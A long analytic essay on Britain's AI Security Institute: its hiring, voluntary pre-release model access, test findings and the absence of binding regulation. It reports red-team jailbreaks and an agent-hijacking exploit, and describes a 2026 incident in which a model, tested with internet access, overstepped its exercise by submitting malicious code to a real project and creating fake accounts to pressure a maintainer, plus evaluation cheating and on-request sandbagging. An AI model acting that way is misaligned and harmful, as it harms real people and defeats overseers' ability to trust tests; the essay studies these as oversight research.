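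The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence started with 30 staff and had 43 by September 2024, according to Trendall (2024), *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*. It had 46 in June 2025. In the financial year to March 2025 it spent £5 million of its £12 million budget, including £3.7 million on salaries. DSIT, which by then housed both units, attributed the underspending mainly to "delays in recruitment". When the press reported this, the department replied that it did not recognise the claims about hiring problems and that finding the best people can take time. The Incubator's *About us* page later listed about 60 staff, still fewer than promised.

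Class Approvals can't explain much of the gap. They matter only when an appointment needs the Commission's consent. The average salary at i.AI was £67,300, well below a director's, so DSIT could have made temporary appointments to most of its posts without that consent. The institute had also built its founding team without the pilot.

Pay is a more likely explanation. The lowest total pay in the institute's advert for programme managers was £85,000, nearly £18,000 above i.AI's average, although a team's average is not strictly comparable with the range for one technical job. The work also differed. Plenty of private firms will pay an engineer to build software that summarises documents, but hardly any employer outside the AI companies can let researchers examine unreleased models, as the institute could. Many of the institute's recruits already thought the risks were serious.

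Yet i.AI's recent adverts had drawn nearly 250 applications, according to someone familiar with the matter, which suggests slow hiring as much as weak demand. The AI Security Institute's *People Adviser* advert describes an in-house personnel team that acts as a "single front door to HR", with support from DSIT's own staff. i.AI, by contrast, was moved twice in the year it underspent. Ministers transferred it from the Cabinet Office and Downing Street to DSIT after the July 2024 election, then merged it into the Government Digital Service in January 2025, according to the page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*. Such reorganisations tend to slow hiring, though nobody has shown that these did.

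The institute and i.AI differed in several ways, and two cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed to their hiring results. The comparison still weakens any inference from the institute to the British state as a whole. Both units belonged to the same government and, from July 2024, to the same department, and both were competing for people who understood AI. Someone who had used i.AI to test the prior that government is incompetent would have found that prior roughly right about hiring.

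## Did AI companies let it test models before release?

The companies let the institute test models before release, but only when they were willing, and later than ministers had led people to expect. Google DeepMind seems to have gone first, around the start of 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI followed later that year. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without giving it to the British testers first, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new ones. The White House changed its position in October. The testing rested on voluntary agreements, which a company can leave without breaking any law.

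### The promises of 2023

Sunak first announced in his London Tech Week speech on 12 June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The offer was also called "deep model access".

Testers can have different levels of access to a model. The most limited is what any paying customer gets, the released model with its safeguards on. If that model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it but was trained to refuse. Access before release lets a tester report problems while the company still has time to fix them. Deeper access includes a version without the trained refusals, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past them, and information about how the safeguards work, which makes their weak points easier to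 find.

Sunak's wording did not commit the companies to any one of these. He said "early or priority", so a company could have kept its word by giving British researchers generous access to a model it had already released.

Sunak went further at Bletchley Park on 2 November, announcing that like-minded governments and AI companies had reached "a landmark agreement" to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The published text was weaker. The British government, as host, issued it as a chair's statement on the summit's session about safety testing. According to the statement, governments and companies recognised that both had a part to play in testing the next generation of models, before and after release, and would collaborate on tests for dangers to national security, safety and society. The statement was not legally binding. It did not name a model,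 a date or a testing body with a right to receive anything, and it set no penalty for a company that declined. Even as a moral commitment, it contained no clear promise by any one company to give a particular model to the British institute.

Ministers nevertheless treated it as such a promise. In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the British government told the Financial Times that access for testing before release was one of the key agreements companies had signed up to there. People close to the companies told the newspaper that the firms had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the results. The companies still wanted to know what the institute was testing for, how long the tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk.

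### Had testing begun by February 2024?

Hogarth reported that month that testing before release had begun. In late April Politico reported that, of the leading companies, only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not let the institute test them, according to four people close to the matter. Anthropic had released its latest models in March and had not yet allowed the institute to test before release either.

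Anthropic's Jack Clark, who had sketched pre-release tests in 2023, told Politico that the company was working with the institute on how they might work, and called them "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected that companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He said Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

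The two accounts are compatible, because Hogarth's statement would be true if only one company had cooperated, and he gave no names or numbers. In May he claimed only that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release. The most likely explanation is that the institute had tested a Google DeepMind model, and that ministers were content to let people think it had tested more.

Some evidence suggests that Politico undercounted. One participant in a LessWrong discussion reported hearing privately, from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the article was badly wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company to give early access. This is hearsay, though it would be hard to refute Politico in public without disclosing plans for unreleased products. Anthropic's launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June is consistent with either account. Anthropic announced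 that the institute had tested the model beforehand and shared the results with its American counterpart. The launch came less than two months after the article, so the talks Clark mentioned must already have been well advanced.

### Did the companies break a promise?

After Politico's report, people on social media accused OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking promises. A writer on LessWrong looked for those promises and found only an ambiguous statement by Sunak, who had reason to overstate his success, and a published plan in which no company committed to submitting future models to the British institute. The writer was more concerned with protecting the value of real commitments than with defending the companies, because companies have less reason to keep their promises if campaigners also punish them for breaking ones they never made.

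Another participant had heard from many people in AI policy, including staff of the institute, that the companies had made such commitments. This participant thought an honest misunderstanding was plausible but still blamed the companies, arguing that they must have known officials believed they had promised access. In this participant's view, a company behaves badly if it leaves a misunderstanding uncorrected because it benefits, then relies on the exact wording of what it said, even if it never lied. The first writer replied that correcting the record is awkward during a negotiation, and contradicting a prime minister in public even more so. A third person doubted that anyone has a duty to rebut rumours, and preferred a narrower rule against being deliberately ambiguous to get credit for a commitment.

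The sceptic was right on the literal question, since the chair's statement contains no such promise. The critic's complaint is harder to dismiss, because the Financial Times had printed the government's version in February and the companies could have corrected it. But the government deserves some of the blame, because Sunak announced a firmer agreement than he had and his officials repeated the claim. If the government wanted to rely on the companies' word, it should have put the terms in writing, with model names and dates. Its failure to do so is modest evidence against its competence in this case.

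### The tests that took place

Testing became regular from mid-2024. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The US institute, the British body's counterpart, is part of the standards agency NIST and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. OpenAI gave both institutes early access to a research version of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

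The institutes then tested two models together. The first was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes tested its ability to help with biological work, break into computer systems, and do software and AI research. Both teams also got past its safeguards with jailbreaks, and the British team could do so routinely. The second was the finished o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The American team found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model it tried. On its own set of tasks, the British team did not find o1 better than the best earlier model.

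The disagreement shows how much such results depend on the choice of tasks. Both teams warned that they had limited time and that their findings did not establish whether either model was safe. The institutes published their results on 19 November and 18 December, 28 and 13 days after the models were released. Neither joint report lists any change that a company made in response.

The institute tested OpenAI's products in much more depth in 2025. OpenAI said in September that, from May, the institute's staff had tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop people using its models to make biological weapons. These included the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and visit websites for a user, and on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model that summer. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that do not refuse requests, its internal policy guidance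 and the written reasoning of its automated misuse monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine one layer at a time.

The institute's testers produced seven "universal" jailbreaks for ChatGPT Agent alone, meaning ones that work on nearly any forbidden question. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports in all, and OpenAI responded by changing product settings, retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous requests and adjusting how it enforced its rules. One of their attacks on GPT-5 got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still fixing the flaw when it published its safety documentation. OpenAI added that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have set off many alerts and eventually lost their account.

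The American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that would have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other defences. The testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

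Most of these details come from OpenAI, which gains from looking cooperative. They are still fairly good evidence, because a company inventing a flattering story would be unlikely to say that government staff repeatedly defeated its defences. They also suggest why the companies gave more access after 2024. By 2025 OpenAI was treating its newest models as possibly able to help a novice make a biological weapon, so it needed people who were skilled at attacking its defences and knew something about weapons. The institute could provide them for free. Its growing staff therefore probably helped it keep access, though the companies' growing worry may have mattered as much.

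In April 2026 Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability alarmed finance ministers and central bankers. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the institute had been running the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with its predecessors on equal terms. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on isolated hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

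Anthropic also trusted the institute with its next model, Mythos 5. In July, the institute tested it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had left the test environment connected to the internet, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August.

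### September and October 2026

Anthropic launched its next pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published that day, explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, which blocked many requests about biology and hacking, but Anthropic offered the more permissive Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users.

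The institute had not tested Mythos 5.1. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given the model only to American vetting organisations, bypassing the institute for the first time. The System Card records outside tests by METR, an American non-profit that was one of the Taskforce's first partners in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Anthropic had announced that only a set of American organisations had access to the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

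Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing, and at first this looked like the company's own choice. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported worry in Britain that Washington alone would judge frontier AI. The Financial Times had found concern inside the institute and elsewhere in government, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The Cabinet Office said publicly that the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

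OpenAI was still cooperating. In the same week, the institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model, which the company released on 3 September and rated "critical" for cybersecurity, as Jones notes.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave the reason "because they're American companies", and said the policy was for the US to review every new frontier model first. The report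 appeared two days after Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations.

If that policy was already in force on 1 September, it would explain the missing Mythos test. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request. The Astra test is harder to explain under that policy. Perhaps American officials had finished with Astra by the time the British started, or they applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested. Neither government has published anything that settles the question.

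On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second Anthropic model in a month to go without a British test. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's two models, because the request is known but OpenAI's compliance is not confirmed. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

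The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account, in which the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied privately. The inclusion of Google DeepMind is odd, because the September reports had named only the other two companies, and no Google model is known to have gone untested.

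The credit to Narayan rests on one newspaper's account of private conversations, and British ministers had good reason to want the reversal to look like their own work. British lobbying may well have helped, but Washington was already softening. Two days before the reversal, Trump's new AI task force had told developers that they must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

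### How long was access missing?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's story, which made the request public, and the Telegraph's. The institute had been without some models for longer.

| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Days to 11 October |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a British test | 1 September | 40 |
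| Anthropic and OpenAI release Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 19 |
| Politico reports the White House request | 24 September | 17 |

For Anthropic, 40 days is the better figure, but the interruption probably began earlier and ended later than that figure assumes. A test before release would have taken place in August, so the institute had already missed it by the launch. The end date, 11 October, is the date of a newspaper report, and neither the companies nor the two governments have announced when the institute next received an unreleased model. For OpenAI the interruption was shorter, since the institute tested Astra at the start of September, and it may have missed only the two models of 22 September.

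Counting days also understates the loss, because the institute can no longer test Mythos 5.1 before its release. It could have studied Fable 5.1 from 1 September like any other customer, but that model's stricter safeguards made it a poor substitute for Mythos 5.1.

The institute's working relationship with Anthropic survived. On 23 October each published an investigation of the July incident. AISI (2026), the institute's report, examines why Mythos 5 went as far as submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Two organisations that had fallen out badly would not have coordinated such an embarrassing pair of reports. But the reports concern an older model, so they do not show that the institute was receiving new ones by then.

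### British competence and other people's goodwill

The British state deserves credit for the two years from mid-2024. Companies let the institute test their models before release even though they had little to fear from refusing, and OpenAI also gave it access to its safeguards and changed products after reading its reports. An ignorant or absent government would have been very unlikely to get this, because the companies would have had no use for its testers and could have satisfied any public promise with a courtesy visit. Judged by the standard of regular testing before release, the evidence from this period favours competence quite strongly, although the slow start and the loose drafting at Bletchley weaken the case somewhat.

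The interruption in September 2026 should hardly change anyone's view of British competence, because it was about equally likely whether the government was highly capable or not. Either way, the White House would have preferred to see American models first, and Anthropic would have had the same reasons to go along. Ministers could have sought a legal duty to share models but chose not to, which was a matter of willingness rather than capacity. Such a duty might not have helped much against a company whose own government was asking for the opposite.

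The interruption is a reason for caution about relying on the companies' goodwill. The White House's move was a request, and Anthropic appears to have complied with it, to the detriment of a partner that had tested its models for two years. Anthropic had reason to be careful, since American export controls had temporarily cut foreign users off from its two newest models in June. It otherwise remained willing to work with outside testers. American non-profits kept testing its models throughout September, and on 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it gave a METR team access like that of its own employees, aiming to help outside evaluators understand its systems as well as it does. But it put its own government's wishes ahead of Britain's, much as Clegg had told Politico in 2024 that Meta would.

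## What has the institute found, and can it act on its findings?

The institute has built testing software that other governments use, measured the abilities of more than 30 AI models, and found weaknesses that companies then fixed. It has also made mistakes, including one that let AI models attack real people. It cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but more than two years later Britain still has no such law.

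### Software that others use

In the spring of 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free program it wrote for testing AI models. Inspect gives a model questions or tasks, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and grades the results. Researchers can use it to run another team's test on a new model without rebuilding the test, so teams can check each other's results. That November the institute added dozens of ready-made tests. Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that other governments and some of the leading AI developers were already using Inspect.

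They did not name these users, so the claim rests on their word. But anyone can download Inspect and judge its quality, which is not true of the institute's private tests. AI companies can write their own testing software, so an incompetent government would be unlikely to produce a program that any of them wanted.

AISI has since published related tools, including some for keeping a model inside a sealed test environment and for analysing long records of what it did there. Ministers have tried to turn this expertise into international influence. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Technology Secretary Liz Kendall described strong interest from other countries after the institute evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. She promised that Britain would publish best practice on testing in July, and the institute published a post on the subject on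 23 July, after its counterparts met in Seoul.

### Two years of measurements

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines two years of test results. The institute usually tested each model on each task ten times, and in several areas it compared the models with human experts.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to someone with under a year's experience | just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50% success, 2025 |
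| Length of hacking task that a model finishes half the time | under 10 minutes, early 2023 | over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% success, late 2023 | over 40% success, mid-2025 |
| Simplified tests of self-replication | 5% success, 2023 | 60% success, 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with people holding doctorates | 40% below, 2022 | 60% above, 2025 |

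The experts scored about 38% on the biology test, which had more than 280 questions, so a score 60% higher would be about 61%. The institute also asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan than those who had only the internet. Because this is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group would imply about 54% in the AI group. The institute confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written plans were feasible, though a novice might still fail to carry one out.

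Companies' safeguards were improving unevenly. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, but the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. It saw no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves to other computers. Some models could deliberately underperform in a test when told to, which would be a serious problem for any testing body if they began doing so unprompted.

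The institute did not set out to compare particular models or developers, and it withheld the details of its most sensitive tests. This probably helps it keep the companies' cooperation, but MPs and customers cannot tell from the results whose safeguards are weakest. Its figures also went out of date quickly. The institute had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling at least every eight months. By May 2026 it had found that the length was doubling every few months and that the newest models had exceeded its previous trends.

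### The July 2026 incident

During the institute's cyber tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people, and *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models did too. The worst case was Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a real software project. This kind of attack is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches its victims through software they rely on. According to AISI, the incident caused no real-world harm.

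The institute should have been better prepared than almost anyone. In April it had put an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, on its own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name and a human operator's identity. On 21 July, two weeks before it disclosed the incident, the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Yet it was still running cyber tests with an internet connection.

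Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model had attacked. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on grounds that did not hold up, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Many plans for supervising AI depend on reading a model's reasoning, which is harder when that reasoning contains plausible but false excuses. The researchers therefore advised testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

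The institute also tightened its sandboxes, monitoring and wider security. On 1 October it published an account of the changes and the remaining work. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and it would have been better to apply that principle earlier.

The incident counts against the institute's competence in the area it knows best, but the institute responded well. It disclosed an embarrassing mistake although Britain has no mandatory system for reporting AI incidents, and then based a new test on the mistake. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

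### Breaking into Zero Energy

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's range The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

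On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity range without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reported that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

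The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 rightly concludes that the result does not show that a customer using the public version could break into a real company.

The setup error weakens the result more than switching off the safeguards does. Switching them off is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, especially since the institute has found weaknesses in every set of safeguards it has tested. The setup error makes it less certain that the models could get in from scratch. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the range was still difficult, at least if that model had the same head start.

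Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. The institute judged that its results supported the rating, so the government could check a company's assessment of its own product against evidence that government staff had gathered.

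Within a day or so, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*) and to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The laboratory result led quickly to official advice, though the advice was for potential victims.

### Have the findings changed what companies do?

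The institute's findings have changed some safeguards. The clearest evidence is from 2025, when OpenAI retrained its misuse detectors and changed product settings after the institute's testers defeated its defences. More recently, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cited a programme of internal and external test attacks followed by fixes. Several outside organisations test OpenAI's models, so it is hard to say how much of that improvement is due to the institute.

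In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that this access had helped identify risks in advance, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Identifying risks is useful, but it does not show that Anthropic changed anything.

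There is no well-documented case of a company delaying or cancelling a release because of the institute's findings. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for 25 days when the institute published its results on supply-chain attacks, and both Astra models were available before the Zero Energy results appeared. The institute may have warned OpenAI privately much earlier. Ilott and Leung said in 2024 that the institute could not publish all of its results because they often contain sensitive material.

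Outsiders may therefore be missing some of the institute's successes, as well as some of the warnings that companies ignored. Parliament has also had trouble getting access. On 7 September 2026, MPs on the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, that a meeting they had requested in July was not confirmed until that week.

### The law that Labour promised

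Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie wants the present government to keep that pledge. Labour won the election in July 2024, and that November Ilott and Leung welcomed its plan to establish the institute by Act of Parliament. They hoped this would give the institute the power and independence it needed, and make clear to developers how they should work with it.

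The plans then stalled. A committee document published by the UK Parliament reports rumours that ministers had postponed the consultation on the bill until the following year. It also quotes the government as saying the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", which critics took to mean it would do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

In a June 2026 debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer demanded an end to the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach". In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described the existing law as patchy and confused, with many regulators and nobody to co-ordinate them. The committee also objected that AI developers can too easily pass legal liability to the businesses that use their systems.

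Ministers would not commit to a particular intervention. On 23 September Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to MPs that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had been waiting to meet the institute, said that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

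The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest criticism on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs praised the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise. But they warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They identified ten gaps in British arrangements.

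Four of the gaps limit what the state can find out. It has no legal right to examine models, there is no independent check on companies' safety claims, reporting incidents is not mandatory, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Another four concern companies' duties. Companies do not have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, they face too few controls on training models and using them internally, and victims of harm have inadequate means of redress. Companies also need stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and keep.

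The other two gaps are the most basic. Britain has not defined which harms and risks it considers unacceptable, and no official has the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Zero Energy shows why both matter. The institute can establish that a model breaks into a hardened network, but no law sets a limit on that ability, and nobody could enforce one if it did.

The delay is better evidence of unwillingness than of weak state capacity, since Britain has not tried to constrain a developer and failed. Still, the government has spent more than two years without deciding how to keep a manifesto promise. It is as slow as the pessimists predicted, though plainly not ignorant.

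### Should the tester also be the regulator?

Giving the institute the power to block releases would be the simplest remedy, but it could make the institute less useful. OpenAI gave it unfinished safeguards and versions of models that do not refuse requests. A company would have good reason to share less with a body that could use the results to ban its product. tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* calls the institute "the trusted partner to AI developers", a status it could find hard to keep as a regulator. Researchers who joined to study models might also dislike spending their time on enforcement and legal appeals.

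A separate regulator could also hold the institute to account. If the institute had been responsible for policing AI incidents in July 2026, it would have had to investigate itself. British aviation has a similar division. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch establishes why aircraft crash and makes recommendations, and the Civil Aviation Authority can ground aircraft. Investigators who do not punish people get candid answers more easily.

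That comparison also shows the weakness of the British arrangement for AI, which has investigators but no regulator equivalent to the Civil Aviation Authority. Companies can ignore the institute's conclusions, or withhold a model from testing, as Anthropic did in September. A respected testing body can even make matters worse if ministers use it as a reason to delay legislation. Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times in May 2026 that she lost sleep over how fast the technology was moving compared with the governments that had to respond.

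The two arguments can mostly be reconciled. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to examine models and leave decisions about their release to a different body. Companies could no longer refuse a test, and the institute would still not punish them. But it would probably lose some goodwill, because a company that has to hand over a model can do the minimum the law requires, while OpenAI did a good deal more in 2025.

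### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks of AI, and Downing Street published it the next day at his request. According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also warned that present safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

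Burnham read his officials' conclusion to a committee of MPs that day, including its uncertainty, and called the moment a dangerous tipping point. The prime minister understood a technical warning and made it public within a day, which is a much better response than pessimists expected of governments.

Burnham's plan relied on persuasion. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Countries would agree that people must be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong, that developers must be open about risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI must benefit the public. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting,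 in Miami. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models.

He did not announce a law on frontier AI. The bill he promised to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would toughen the rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would help Britain withstand an attack by a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, but it would not govern the model's release.

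There is a reasonable case for seeking an international agreement before a British law. *Guardrails for growth*, a paper by MPs, acknowledged that American and Chinese firms, which are beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could set conditions for selling a model in its market, but a company might launch elsewhere first. In September, the US government had also shown that it could interrupt British testing with a request. An agreement that included the United States would be worth far more than a British law alone.

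The drawback is that the G20 leaders will not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham himself conceded that the world could not wait that long. Even if the G20 decides that independent experts must be able to check developers' work, Britain will still need a law to give its own experts the right to do so.

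## What happened to the British and American institutes when governments changed?

Both institutes survived. The British one came through a change of governing party and then another change of prime minister with more staff, more money and a slightly narrower remit. The American one kept testing models under President Trump and signed up more companies, but by November 2026 it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and was reporting informally to the White House. That year the American government forced a company to take two models off the market, which the British government has no legal power to do.

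| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | Ministers created it through a policy paper and can abolish it without legislation | A Commerce Department unit inside the standards agency NIST, which the commerce secretary reshaped by announcement |
| Budget | About $80 million a year, with an extra £120 million ($161 million) announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year |
| Staff | About 200 in June 2026 | "Tiny", in the Associated Press's description |
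| Leadership | Two directors who share the job | Lost two directors between April and July 2026, and has had an acting head since |
| Remit | Serious risks with a bearing on security, but not bias or freedom of speech | National security risks, rival countries' models and the interests of American industry |
| Access to models | Voluntary, and interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary agreements with five companies |

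### Britain under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservatives lost power in July 2024, eight months after he founded the institute. The handover was an easy test for the institute, because Labour had campaigned for stronger AI rules and soon planned to establish it in law. Keir Starmer's government did not pass that law, so the institute still depended on ministers wanting to keep it.

Starmer's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and promised the institute would work with the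 Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on the risks from frontier models. He also dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit.

Critics disliked both the additions and the cuts. AI Now, a research group that studies the power of AI companies, thought the defence partnership showed the government turning towards military and intelligence uses of AI, which carry security risks of their own. UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology, quoted one critic who was "deeply concerned" that the institute would no longer cover bias and warned that its narrower remit could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. The critic pointed out that the government had earlier promised to tackle those harms through the institute.

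Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, saying that his department would deal with bias through other schemes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination by AI. That only partly answers the critics, since supporting such projects is not the same as testing a frontier model for bias before its release.

Kyle's letter also widened the institute's job by telling it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He probably had China in mind, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable open model a month earlier. He also kept the subject that had drawn many of the institute's researchers to it, the possibility that risks come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Citing the International AI Safety Report, led by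 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that Britain must not ignore this possibility.

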